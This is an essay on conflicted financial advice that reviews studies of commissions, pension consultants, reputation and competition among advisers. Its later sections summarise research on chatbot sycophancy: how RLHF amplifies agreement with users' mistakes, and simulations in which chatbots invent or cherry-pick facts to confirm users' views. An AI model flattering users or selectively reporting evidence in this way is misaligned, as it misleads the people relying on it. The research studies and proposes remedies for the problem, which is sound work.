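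Agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable policy would have paid a higher commission. This does not fit the simple account that agents push whatever pays most. Commissions could still explain it if contradicting customers loses sales, because a smaller commission that an agent is likely to get may be worth more than a larger one that he probably won't. Agents corrected customers more often when they faced a rival. When customers needed term insurance but believed in whole life, agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy if the customer said the belief came from another agent rather than a friend.

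In the United States, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that were profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others went against the advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of index funds, which track the whole market and charge very little. Advisers encouraged the clients who were chasing returns. They also recommended actively managed funds, which charge more because managers pick the investments. They did so even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio, which an adviser who only wanted to please would have left alone.

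Schoar told Congress that honest advisers may struggle to compete if many consumers know little about finance, because less scrupulous rivals can attract those consumers with exaggerated claims.

Both audits found bad advice that profited the adviser, but neither compared advisers on commission with similar advisers on a fixed fee. A 2005 laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, which Inderst and Ottaviani describe, did vary the pay. People guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. When the advisers were paid more for high guesses instead of accurate ones, the guesses were 28% higher.

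From July 2010, Indian insurance agents had to disclose their commission on one type of policy, which combined insurance with investment in shares. Anagol and colleagues found that agents became about 25 percentage points less likely to recommend it and moved to whole life policies, whose commissions they did not have to disclose. The drop was 19 points after allowing for differences between the agents visited before and after the change. It is hard to see why agents would have switched if they had recommended the first policy only because they believed it was best.

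### Advisers who follow their own advice

Advisers who knowingly recommend bad investments are unlikely to buy them for themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested this in Canada and found that most advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'.

Two Canadian firms provided records from 1999 to 2013 for 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients. Annual fund expenses averaged 2.43% in the advisers' own portfolios and 2.36% in their clients'. Both groups held almost only actively managed funds and tended to buy funds that had recently done well. After all fees and commissions, both trailed comparable market benchmarks by about three percentage points a year.

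Clients might have chosen advisers who already shared their tastes, so Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, about 1% of these clients' purchases coincided with a purchase by their future adviser. Afterwards, the share was more than four times as high. The advisers evidently led their clients to buy the funds they bought for themselves.

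Linnainmaa and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that advisers hold expensive funds just so they can tell clients they own them too. Of the more than 400 advisers in the data who stopped advising, most kept a portfolio at the firm. They went on buying actively managed funds that were just as expensive for their type, although they had no clients left to impress. Advisers with a lot of their own money at stake, relative to their clients' money, invested more like their clients, not less. The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were worse on average, and advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

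If these advisers were sincere, a ban on commissions would do little to change their advice. They already follow the advice they give clients, and it is poor because they are wrong about actively managed funds. They look more like uninformed advisers than dishonest ones. The market also did little to drive them out of business. Clients of the advisers with the best personal returns earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of those with the worst, yet the best-performing advisers did not have the most clients. Advisers who held expensive, poorly diversified portfolios had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

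The Indian agents may have been sincere too. Anagol and colleagues note that the official study guide for new agents described whole life insurance as a product that nothing else could replicate. Deccan Chronicle's *Majority of life insurance customers say agents prioritize commissions over their needs* describes a report on the Indian market in which 60% of agents did not understand the internal rate of return, the yearly return that a policy earns on its premiums. An agent who can't work out that return can't know that a term policy and a savings account would do better. But ignorance alone does not explain why agents stopped recommending a policy once they had to disclose their commission on it.

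The Canadian evidence does not rule out commissions as a cause either. In *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, but attributed most of the variation in advisers' pay to the advisers' beliefs. In the 2018 draft, they warn that advisers elsewhere may behave differently, and that some firms may respond to bad incentives by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds.

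Commissions could have a similar effect even if nobody hires advisers for their beliefs. Someone convinced that most people should hold cheap index funds would probably struggle to live on the commissions those funds pay, and might choose another career. People who believe in expensive funds can recommend them sincerely and make a living. This would fit another Canadian finding, that advisers already invested in much the same way before they had any clients. In that case a ban on commissions might improve advice after all, but only slowly, as different people entered the trade.

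### Whether clients would gain from a ban

Even a ban that improved advice might leave clients no better off. Chang and Szydlowski (2017), in *The Market for Conflicted Advice*, model advisers who are paid only if the client invests. The advisers know everything about the asset they specialise in and want to persuade every client to buy it, but they have to compete for clients by committing in advance to how much they will reveal. Clients understand the advisers' motives and choose the one who offers them the most after costs.

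Clients care about the value of advice minus its cost, so an adviser who charges more has to reveal more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client could get a net benefit of 50 from another adviser. An adviser who earns commissions and charges no fee can slant his advice as long as it is still worth 50 to the client. If commissions are banned, he has no reason to slant it, and his advice is worth 80. He can then charge a fee of 30, which leaves the client with 50, as before. In the model, the gain from better advice and the higher fee cancel exactly, provided that advisers are scarcer than clients.

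Financial knowledge does help clients in this model, including knowledge held by other clients. Advisers prefer poorly informed clients because they are easier to persuade. When some clients become better informed, advisers compete more for those who are still poorly informed and have to offer them better information.

The result depends on clients knowing that commissions can bias advice. Inderst and Ottaviani also find that a ban on commissions leaves wary clients no better off, though in their model this is because the seller has enough market power to take any gain. Trusting clients do benefit from a ban, but Chang and Szydlowski's model doesn't include any. How much a real ban would help therefore depends largely on how many people take free advice at face value.

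Commissions can explain why advice leans towards particular products, but not why a pension consultant on a fixed fee might know very little. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser finds out what suits the client only because someone may penalise him for unsuitable advice. If the trustees cannot judge the consultant's strategy for decades, that penalty is small. Suppose it is 5 instead of 100, and the other numbers in the table stay the same. Finding out what suits the client is then worth 1.5 to him without a commission and at most 2.1 with one. If it costs him 35, he will recommend the usual mix of shares and bonds without checking whether it suits the fund, however the fund pays him.

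## The view that clients pay for reassurance and agreement

Trustees may keep a bad pension consultant because they can't tell that he is bad. They may also keep him because he calms their nerves or tells them that they were right all along. Clients know at once whether an adviser has made them feel better, so reassurance is not a credence good, and this makes it easier to sell than accuracy.

### Paying for peace of mind

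Professional fund managers in the United States trail the market by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after fees. Some studies put the gap at two points when they include payments to brokers and advisers. Anyone comfortable with a cheap index fund could avoid most of this cost. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) argue that many people are too anxious to invest alone and hire a manager they trust, much like patients who go to a doctor they trust. They note that many leading managers advertise trust, experience and dependability instead of past returns.

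In their model, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and friends, and does not depend on results. Its effect is to make risk feel smaller. Suppose that shares return R more than a bank account on average, with variance σ, and that a manager charges a fee f on each dollar he invests in them. A client who puts a fraction x of his wealth into shares gets a benefit of

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ,

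where a is his anxiety about taking risks with this manager. The first term is his expected gain after the fee, and the second is the discomfort of bearing the risk. He does best by choosing x = (R − f)/(aσ), so he invests more with a manager he trusts more. On his own he would be infinitely anxious and leave everything in the bank.

Two equally skilled managers compete by cutting their fees. If every client trusted both equally, the fee would fall to the managers' costs, which are zero in the model. But each client trusts one manager more, and a number θ between 0 and 1 measures how widely clients vary in their reluctance to switch. Both managers end up charging

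f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2.

If R is 6%, the fee is 1% when θ is 0.5 and 1.5% when θ is 1. A client will stay with a manager who charges 1.5% rather than switch to one who charges 0.5% if the cheaper manager would make him at least one and a half times as anxious.

This model shows that clients will pay well for something unrelated to knowledge, though not that knowing less earns a manager more, since both managers know the same things. If studying does not increase trust, a manager has little reason to do it.

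### Leaving profitable mistakes alone

Trust becomes more harmful when clients are wrong about what to buy. The fee is a fixed fraction of the return the client expects, and he invests more when he expects a higher return. The manager's profit on each type of investment is therefore proportional to the square of the return the client expects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client can choose between two equally risky funds. He expects a fashionable technology fund to beat the bank by 8% and a dull fund to beat it by 4%, but the true figures are 4% and 6%. The manager's profit is proportional to 8² + 4² = 80. If the client knew the true figures, it would be proportional to 4² + 6² = 52, so correcting him would cost the manager about a third of the profit. By the same formula, a manager would gain by correcting a client who was too gloomy about both funds. The manager has reason to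 leave a mistake alone only when it makes the client invest more or accept a higher fee.

A manager might still resist fashion to earn better returns and attract clients later. Gennaioli and colleagues find that this motive works when clients trust all managers equally, because competition has already driven today's profits to zero and a manager has nothing to lose by buying what is out of favour. When clients are so attached to their managers that they never leave, managers follow fashion if they care little about future profits, or if luck affects returns so much that good results reveal little about skill. The model was too complicated to solve in general for the cases in between. As a real example of managers following fashion, Gennaioli and colleagues cite those who specialised in cheap, unfashionable shares but moved towards technology stocks during the internet bubble because their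 clients wanted them.

### Advisers judged by agreement

An adviser may also agree with a client because the client has no other way to judge him. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen in a firm where supervisors judge workers subjectively. In the economist Robin Hanson's account of the model, in his blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss asks an employee to study and estimate some number. The boss has a rough estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn the true answer. To make the employee work, she pays him more the closer his estimate comes to hers.

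Paying an employee to match his manager's estimate is sensible as long as he has no idea what she thinks. Both are estimating the same number, so his best guess at her estimate is his own, and studying harder brings him closer to hers on average. But suppose a pension consultant is paid this way. His research suggests that shares will return 3% a year, but a trustee lets slip that she expects about 6%. If he considers her remark and his research equally good guides to her final opinion, he will report 4.5%. The more clearly she states her view, the closer he moves to 6%, and the less she learns from his research.

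Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without such incentives, accepting less effort in return for honesty. But *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a suitably designed contract can make the worker both study and report truthfully. Yes-men may therefore be a sign of badly designed pay, as critics of commissions would expect.

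Hanson objects that the boss in the model should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, but most real bosses who have yes-men make their views clear. He suggests that they may be showing dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. Pension trustees could be in a similar position. If they have to defend their strategy to the fund's members, a consultant's agreement helps them whether or not he has done any research.

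A well-meaning adviser can also tell clients what they will accept. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who shares the client's preferences among several projects but ignores what she could gain by rejecting them all. When that gain is moderate, he steers her towards projects that look better to her, even if both of them would be better off with another. A consultant might recommend property because he fears the trustees would reject his first choice and leave the money in the bank.

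### Training AI systems on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers then train a separate program, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

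Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's mistake. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising, and adds that he thinks the answer is yes. (It is no.) Let p(y) be the probability that the original chatbot gives answer y, and r(y) the answer's score. In the idealised case, training makes the new probability proportional to

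p(y) × exp(βr(y)),

where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. Let p₁ be the original share of answers that agree with the user and p₀ the share that correct him. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(βr) within those two groups. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is small, this condition means that agreeing answers score higher on average.

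Here is an example with invented numbers, based on a case in the paper's appendix.

| Answer | Original share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that muscle turns into fat | 40% | 1 |
| Corrects the user in a plain way | 54% | 0 |
| Corrects the user extremely well | 6% | 2 |

The corrections have an average score of 0.2, against 1 for agreement, so weak training makes the chatbot agree more.

| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that agree |
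|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 25% |

The best answer is a correction, but few corrections are that good, so agreement rises at first. Stronger training favors the rare excellent correction, and agreement drops below its original level once β passes about 2.2. Agreement can also fall first and then rise, if the highest scores go to a few especially pleasing answers that agree with the user.

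The scores come from raters' choices. In the standard model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so a difference of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. In the example, raters prefer agreement to a plain correction 73% of the time, and prefer an excellent correction to agreement just as often. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the gap between the average scores equals the average log odds in favour of agreement. Weak training therefore increases agreement whenever this average is positive. Because it is an average of log odds, a few answers that raters overwhelmingly reject can outweigh many that they slightly prefer.

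Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Raters who share the mistake are like Prendergast's supervisor, who can judge a report only against her own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as most clients do when they judge their own advisers.

The formula also suggests that knowledge gives some protection. If the original chatbot had agreed with the user only 1% of the time, the same scores at β = 1 would raise this to 1.6%. Training on approval does the most damage where the original chatbot's answers were already split between agreeing and disagreeing.

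Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using questions in which users suggested wrong answers or challenged the chatbot's own. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set led to more agreement, while on the others it led to less. Style may explain some of the difference in scores, since the instructions used to produce agreement also made the answers more encouraging. Correction scored higher on average for most questions, so approval and accuracy conflict only some of the time.

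Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example, a penalty of 0.51 at β = 1 brings agreement back to exactly 40%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained chatbot least. It does nothing about the 40% that was there before training, though, and developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, although others have reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

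Rewarding honesty more than flattery might not be enough either. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a system that cannot represent approval of honesty and approval of flattery separately. If its estimate of the probability that flattery wins approval is θ, its estimate for honesty has to be 1 − θ. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones. A system that always flatters gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get 40%, and continues to flatter. It would switch to honesty only if more than a quarter of its answers were already honest.

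The assumption is artificial, and a system without this limitation would choose honesty. But a human adviser who has never contradicted a client also lacks evidence about how clients would react, and might wrongly conclude from years of satisfied clients that they would not tolerate disagreement.

### Misleading a rational user

Agreement can mislead even clients who reason well and have no wish for flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts undecided. In each round she states an opinion, and if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them.

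An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up. The sycophantic chatbot isn't told whether vaccines are safe, and its only objective is to confirm what the user said in that round.

The user updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but she assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each report of danger multiplies her odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. After twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

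Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, of up to 100 rounds, at each of several levels of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of a false claim when the chatbot was impartial. Half of them did when it was sycophantic in every round, because its reports contained no information and only reinforced whichever opinion the user expressed first. A chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten still misled significantly more users than an impartial one did.

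A rule against inventing facts helps, but a truthful chatbot can still choose which of the two facts to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot gives her an alarming fact whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which is 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it gives her an alarming fact only when both are alarming, which is 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she hears alarming facts 40% of the time on average, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and tends to drift towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure of danger, she hears alarming facts more than half the time and tends to drift away from the truth. Three alarming facts in a row at the start, which can easily happen by chance, make her 77% sure.

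This resembles deception in Caminada's sense, except that the chatbot doesn't know that the user's conclusion is false.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew exactly how the chatbot flattered people but not how often. Far fewer of these users went badly wrong. But when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds, it still misled significantly more of them than an impartial one would have. Heavier flattery was easier to notice. These users were more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

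The remaining risk is small for any one user. If her picture of the chatbot is accurate and she starts out undecided, Bayesian updating limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate affects many people when a billion use chatbots. But the user in their model has no other source of information. A doctor or a newspaper would give her evidence that did not depend on what she had just said.

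Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion about people trying to discover a rule. Suppose the sequence 2-4-6 fits the rule, and someone guesses that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot that chooses examples to suit the guess might offer 8-10-12. If the user thinks the chatbot picked this at random from all the sequences that fit the rule, she should become more confident, because most other rules would allow many sequences that don't go up by two. But the example gives her no new information about the rule, since the chatbot built it from her guess.

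Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, using the rule that all three numbers had to be even. Of those who saw randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to a chatbot with no special instructions. Among people who saw examples chosen to contradict their guesses, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who saw examples chosen to confirm them, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports choosing evidence without regard to the client's opinion more strongly than it supports always contradicting the client.

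### When reassurance is worth the money

The best defence of paying for reassurance is that it can get people to do sensible things they would otherwise be too afraid to do. Suppose a timid saver has $100,000 in the bank, and shares are likely to earn six percentage points a year more. A manager he trusts persuades him to put half of it into shares, for an annual fee of 1.5% of the amount invested. On average, the saver gains $3,000 a year and pays $750 of it to the manager. He could have kept the full $3,000 by buying an index fund himself, but he wouldn't have bought one. Even if the manager knows only what is in a beginner's guide to investing, the saver is on average $2,250 a year better off, and he worries less about the risk than he would have alone.

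In *Money Doctors*, clients with accurate beliefs about returns are always better off having managers available, despite the fees. Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study by John Chalmers and Jonathan Reuter that fits this account. Among people whose age, income and similar characteristics made them likely to use an adviser, those who did took more investment risk than those who did not. Gennaioli and colleagues concede that clients' trust may be partly an illusion, but argue that even misplaced trust can help if it gets people to invest. Two of them, Shleifer and Vishny, disclose that they co-founded an investment firm, in which Vishny still has a stake.

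The defence depends on what the client would have done without advice. Someone who would have bought the index fund anyway wastes $750 a year on the same manager. The defence also works best when the client is wrong only about how frightened to be. If he is wrong about what to buy, his trust gives the manager a reason to leave the mistake uncorrected, and Gennaioli and colleagues describe such managers as abusing that trust. Similarly, a chatbot's encouragement could help a user who knows that vaccines are safe but is nervous about needles. If she is unsure whether they are safe, a chatbot that readily agrees with her could talk her out of getting one.

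## The view that reputation and competition keep advisers honest

Economists have long regarded reputation as a private way of enforcing promises. An adviser who cheats a client risks losing that client's business for years, and probably other people's too. On this view, markets can keep advisers honest even if courts and regulators do nothing.

### The value of future business

In the opening example of the two consultants, an uninformed adviser whose clients found him out lost 2,000. People who trust the market would say that this is far too low. If the informed adviser earns 600 every year, those future earnings are worth 12,000 today at an interest rate of 5%. An uninformed adviser who would lose 12,000 if caught comes out ahead only if clients have less than a 4% chance of catching him each year, compared with 24% in the original example.

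Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is enough to keep firms honest. They assume that firms care only about money and that no court will enforce a promise about quality. They also assume that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all by the next period. Even then, a firm has nothing to lose by cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest work, because it makes no profit on future sales.

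Honest advisers therefore have to charge more than their costs. Let p be the yearly price per client, c the cost of being informed, k the cost of only seeming informed, and r the interest rate. An honest adviser earns p − c every year, which is worth (p − c)/r today. A cheat earns p − k at the end of the first year and nothing after that, which is worth (p − k)/(1 + r). Honesty pays at least as well if

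(p − c)/r ≥ (p − k)/(1 + r),

which simplifies to

p ≥ c + r(c − k).

The adviser must earn a premium equal to the interest on what he could save by cheating. With the earlier costs of 40 and 10 and an interest rate of 5%, the premium is only 1.5, so a price of 41.5 is enough to keep him honest. At a price of 40, he would gain about 29 by cheating and nothing by staying honest.

This version assumes that a cheat has no more clients than an honest adviser. In Klein and Leffler's model, cheats can sell more because their work costs less to produce. At 5% interest, a high enough price still keeps firms honest unless cheating would add more than 20 times their honest sales.

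Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". Customers who understand this will avoid any firm that charges less, because a firm with too little to lose will cheat them. In Staab and Caminada's simulation, by contrast, a low price could attract clients but not deter them.

High prices also attract new firms, which cannot win customers by undercutting. They compete instead by spending money they could not recover if customers left, for example on advertising, an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit the shop. Klein and Leffler argue that this spending works like a deposit that a firm forfeits if it cheats. A pension consultant's marble lobby might then be a sign of honesty, but only if trustees would eventually discover bad advice and leave. Otherwise, the consultant is just spending money to seem informed.

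### What a clean record is worth

Reputation can also affect what individual advisers earn. *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors* (Gervais and Thanassoulis, 2025) models careers with a junior stage and a senior stage. A standard investment suits some clients, and a specialised fund, which charges a fee and may pay commissions, suits the others. Some advisers always recommend what suits the client, and the rest cheat when it is profitable. A regulator catches some of the cheats and publishes their names. Clients prefer senior advisers with clean records and bid up their pay until advisers with blemished records are equally good value.

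Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client has $100,000 to invest and the specialised fund charges 2%. The fund suits 30% of clients, and three-quarters of advisers are ethical. If a junior adviser puts the wrong client into the fund, there is a 50% chance of a bad result, after which the regulator catches him 40% of the time, so his overall chance of being caught is 20%. By the model's formulas, a clean record will raise his senior pay by about $1,090. If he values later pay as much as current pay, cheating therefore costs him about $218 on average. The fund, which collects a $2,000 fee from the client, can offset this loss with a $218 commission.

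If the regulator starts catching 60% of these cases, the fund raises its commission to about $332 and unethical juniors cheat as often as before. They stop only when the regulator catches more than about 66%. The fund has to pay the commission on every sale, including sales to clients who belong in the fund anyway, and beyond that point the extra business is not worth the expense.

Unethical senior advisers always cheat in this model because they have no future pay to protect. When Gervais and Thanassoulis add a middle stage to the career, misconduct becomes more likely as advisers get older. The paper cites research by Egan, Matvos and Seru in which more than 12% of American financial advisers acquired a misconduct record between 2005 and 2015, so misconduct evidently remains common despite the reward for a clean record.

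The model also assumes that every adviser knows which investment suits the client. A clean record is therefore evidence of honesty but not much evidence of knowledge. The Canadian advisers who sincerely believed in expensive funds could have kept clean records for their whole careers.

### Equal margins

Reputation takes time to build, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that an expert may be honest even with a client he will never see again, depending on how he sets his prices.

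Erlei (2025) gives a simple numerical version in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. A client has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10 to her. A cheap service costs the expert 2 and solves only the small problem, while an expensive service costs him 6 and solves either. The client can see which service she received, but not which one she needed. Experts post their prices in whole numbers before the client chooses an expert.

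| Prices | Expert's profit on each service | What he provides | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | The service she needs | 5 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the cheap one | 2 |
| 2 and 7 | 0 and 1 | Always the expensive one | 3 |

At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 on either service and has no reason to mislead her. If one service earned him more, he would always recommend it. Clients who know his costs can work this out from the price list and choose an expert whose margins are equal, so competition rewards experts for making themselves trustworthy.

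Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove the result for clients who are all alike, who have to accept treatment once the expert has examined them, and who can verify which service they received. Without verification, an expert would provide the cheap service and charge for the expensive one. In Erlei's example, clients expect this and the price of the expensive service falls to 3, so they gain 2 on average. Making experts liable for unsolved problems can replace verification. Experts then charge everyone 5, even for the cheap service, and clients again gain 5 on average.

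Verification here only requires the client to know what she got. Pension trustees, for example, can see whether their fund bought shares or bonds. A consultant on a fixed fee earns the same whichever he recommends, so his margins on the two are nearly equal.

Competition determines who benefits from this honesty. By Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formula, an expert with no rivals would also choose equal margins, but he would charge 8 and 12. The client would get the right service and gain nothing on average. Hu and Lei similarly find that when a single expert sets his own prices, monitoring what he tells clients generally does not help them, because he can raise his prices to take the benefit. If someone else sets the prices, equal margins with full disclosure produce the greatest total gain.

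Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention two real examples of equal margins: garages that charge a uniform hourly rate, and insurance brokers, who they say earn similar amounts on different products. The insurance example does not fit India, where agents earned far more on some policies than on others. Laboratory experiments have also contradicted the prediction. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2016) attributes this result to differences in how much sellers care about other people.

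A more basic difficulty for advice is that equal margins give the expert no reason to find out what the client needs. They remove his reason to lie by making him indifferent between the two services, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert does the right thing. That is reasonable if he already knows what the right thing is. But suppose that examining the client properly takes effort equivalent to losing 0.5, and that she cannot tell whether he did it. At prices of 3 and 7, he is left with 0.5 if he examines her and 1 if he guesses.

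### Competing persuaders

Clients might also learn the truth by listening to several biased advisers. Adversarial trials and arguments for a free press rely on the same idea. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) asked when competition produces more information, and began with an example in which it produces less.

Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half are sceptics, who buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of all patients who buy each company's drug.

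| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The companies would sell the most in total if both revealed their results, because some sceptics would start buying. But a company that reveals bad news about its own drug sends patients to its rival. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Patients would be better informed if the companies merged.

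The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each then wants to expose its rival's failures, and patients can learn everything about both drugs.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem generalises this. They call a market *Blackwell-connected* if each persuader, whatever the others reveal, can alone produce any more informative outcome that the group could produce together. In such a market, competition never leaves clients less informed than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. In any other market, competition leaves clients less informed than collusion for some persuader preferences.

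In the slides for a talk, Gentzkow and Kamenica explain the reasoning with a simpler game in which players add numbers to a common total. If the best total for the group is higher than the current one, at least one player must prefer it and can reach it by adding the difference himself, so the current total cannot last. Information works the same way when any one persuader can supply whatever is missing, since nobody can take back what another has revealed.

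Other work supports the optimistic view. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who reveal information about their own proposals, and finds that they reveal more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. In a laboratory test in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing persuaders together revealed more than one did alone.

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that information costs nothing to produce. They point out that if it were costly, persuaders who all wanted it revealed might each leave others to produce it. The theorem is therefore about advisers who might withhold information and does not show that competition would make a pension consultant study.

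### AI providers that want to steer their users

A drug company might offer doctors an AI system that favours its own products. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can protect users when every provider has an agenda like this. In their model, each provider first commits to how its system will behave in conversation. Each user then picks the system that will help her most, talks to it and makes a decision.

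Whether competition keeps advisers honest depends on whether their biases offset each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drug A is right for half of patients and drug B for the rest. Each company values a correctly treated patient at 1 and a sale of its own drug at 2, so it gains from selling its drug even to patients who need the other one. But every patient gets one of the two drugs, so the companies' combined payoff from sales is always 2 per patient. Their total payoff therefore rises only when more patients get the right drug.

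If doctors prescribe drug A to everyone, they are right half the time, and the average payoff per patient is 2.5 for company A and 0.5 for company B. If B offers a system that truthfully identifies the right drug, doctors will switch to it and each company's payoff will be 2, a loss of 0.5 for A and a gain of 1.5 for B. Whenever users do badly in a market like this, at least one provider gains by serving them better.

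Collina and colleagues prove a general version for many users with different aims. They require each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Each user's interests must then be roughly a weighted sum of the providers' parts for her, with no negative weights. If providers can also treat each user separately, each user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a provider that knew what all the providers know and wanted only to help her. If the companies in the drug example cared only about their own sales, no weighted sum of their payoffs would depend on whether patients got the right drug, so the condition would fail and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

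Tailoring matters because a provider may want to inform one user and keep another ignorant. Suppose two AI companies each own a stake in one of two rival shop chains. A company's payoff is 0.25 if its own chain opens a shop in the right place, plus 0.75 if the other chain opens no shop. Without information, neither chain will open a shop.

If each AI company has to offer the same system to everyone, it can't inform its own chain without also informing the rival. Doing so would cut its payoff from 0.75 to 0.25, so both companies reveal nothing. With separate systems, each company can raise its payoff to 1 by informing only its own chain. When both do this, both chains are fully informed and each company's payoff falls to 0.25, so tailoring helps the chains and hurts the companies. Collina and colleagues also identify a stricter condition that can protect users without tailoring, which is that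 providers' interests are built from those of the users.

A test of the two conditions used a set of opinion survey questions, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for providers. Combinations of models matched most groups' views well, and larger combinations did better, but the errors were about 40% larger under the stricter condition. This is some evidence that differences between models could cancel out. It is weaker evidence about commercial motives, because a model's answers to a survey need not reflect what its owner wants to sell.

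The theorem also takes the providers' knowledge as given. Competition leads them to share what they all know, which may not be much. And users have to recognise which system helps them most. Collina and colleagues suggest that people can learn this by trying several, which is realistic for a programmer whose code either runs or fails. But a trustee could try ten systems and still not know which had the best strategy for the next forty years.

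### Wary listeners

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool. Humans benefit from communication only if they are not misled too often, so he thinks they evolved ways of judging what others tell them, which he calls *open vigilance*. People compare a message with what they already believe and consider the arguments for it. They also consider whether the speaker is likely to know the answer and to care about the listener's interests.

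Mercier tested the idea against famous examples of gullibility. According to Harkness's (2020) review of his book, he concluded that Nazi propaganda did not win over most people, and that even flat-earth believers keep that belief separate from the rest of their lives. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says that dozens, perhaps hundreds, of experiments show that people change their minds in the right direction when they hear a good argument or a fact from someone they trust.

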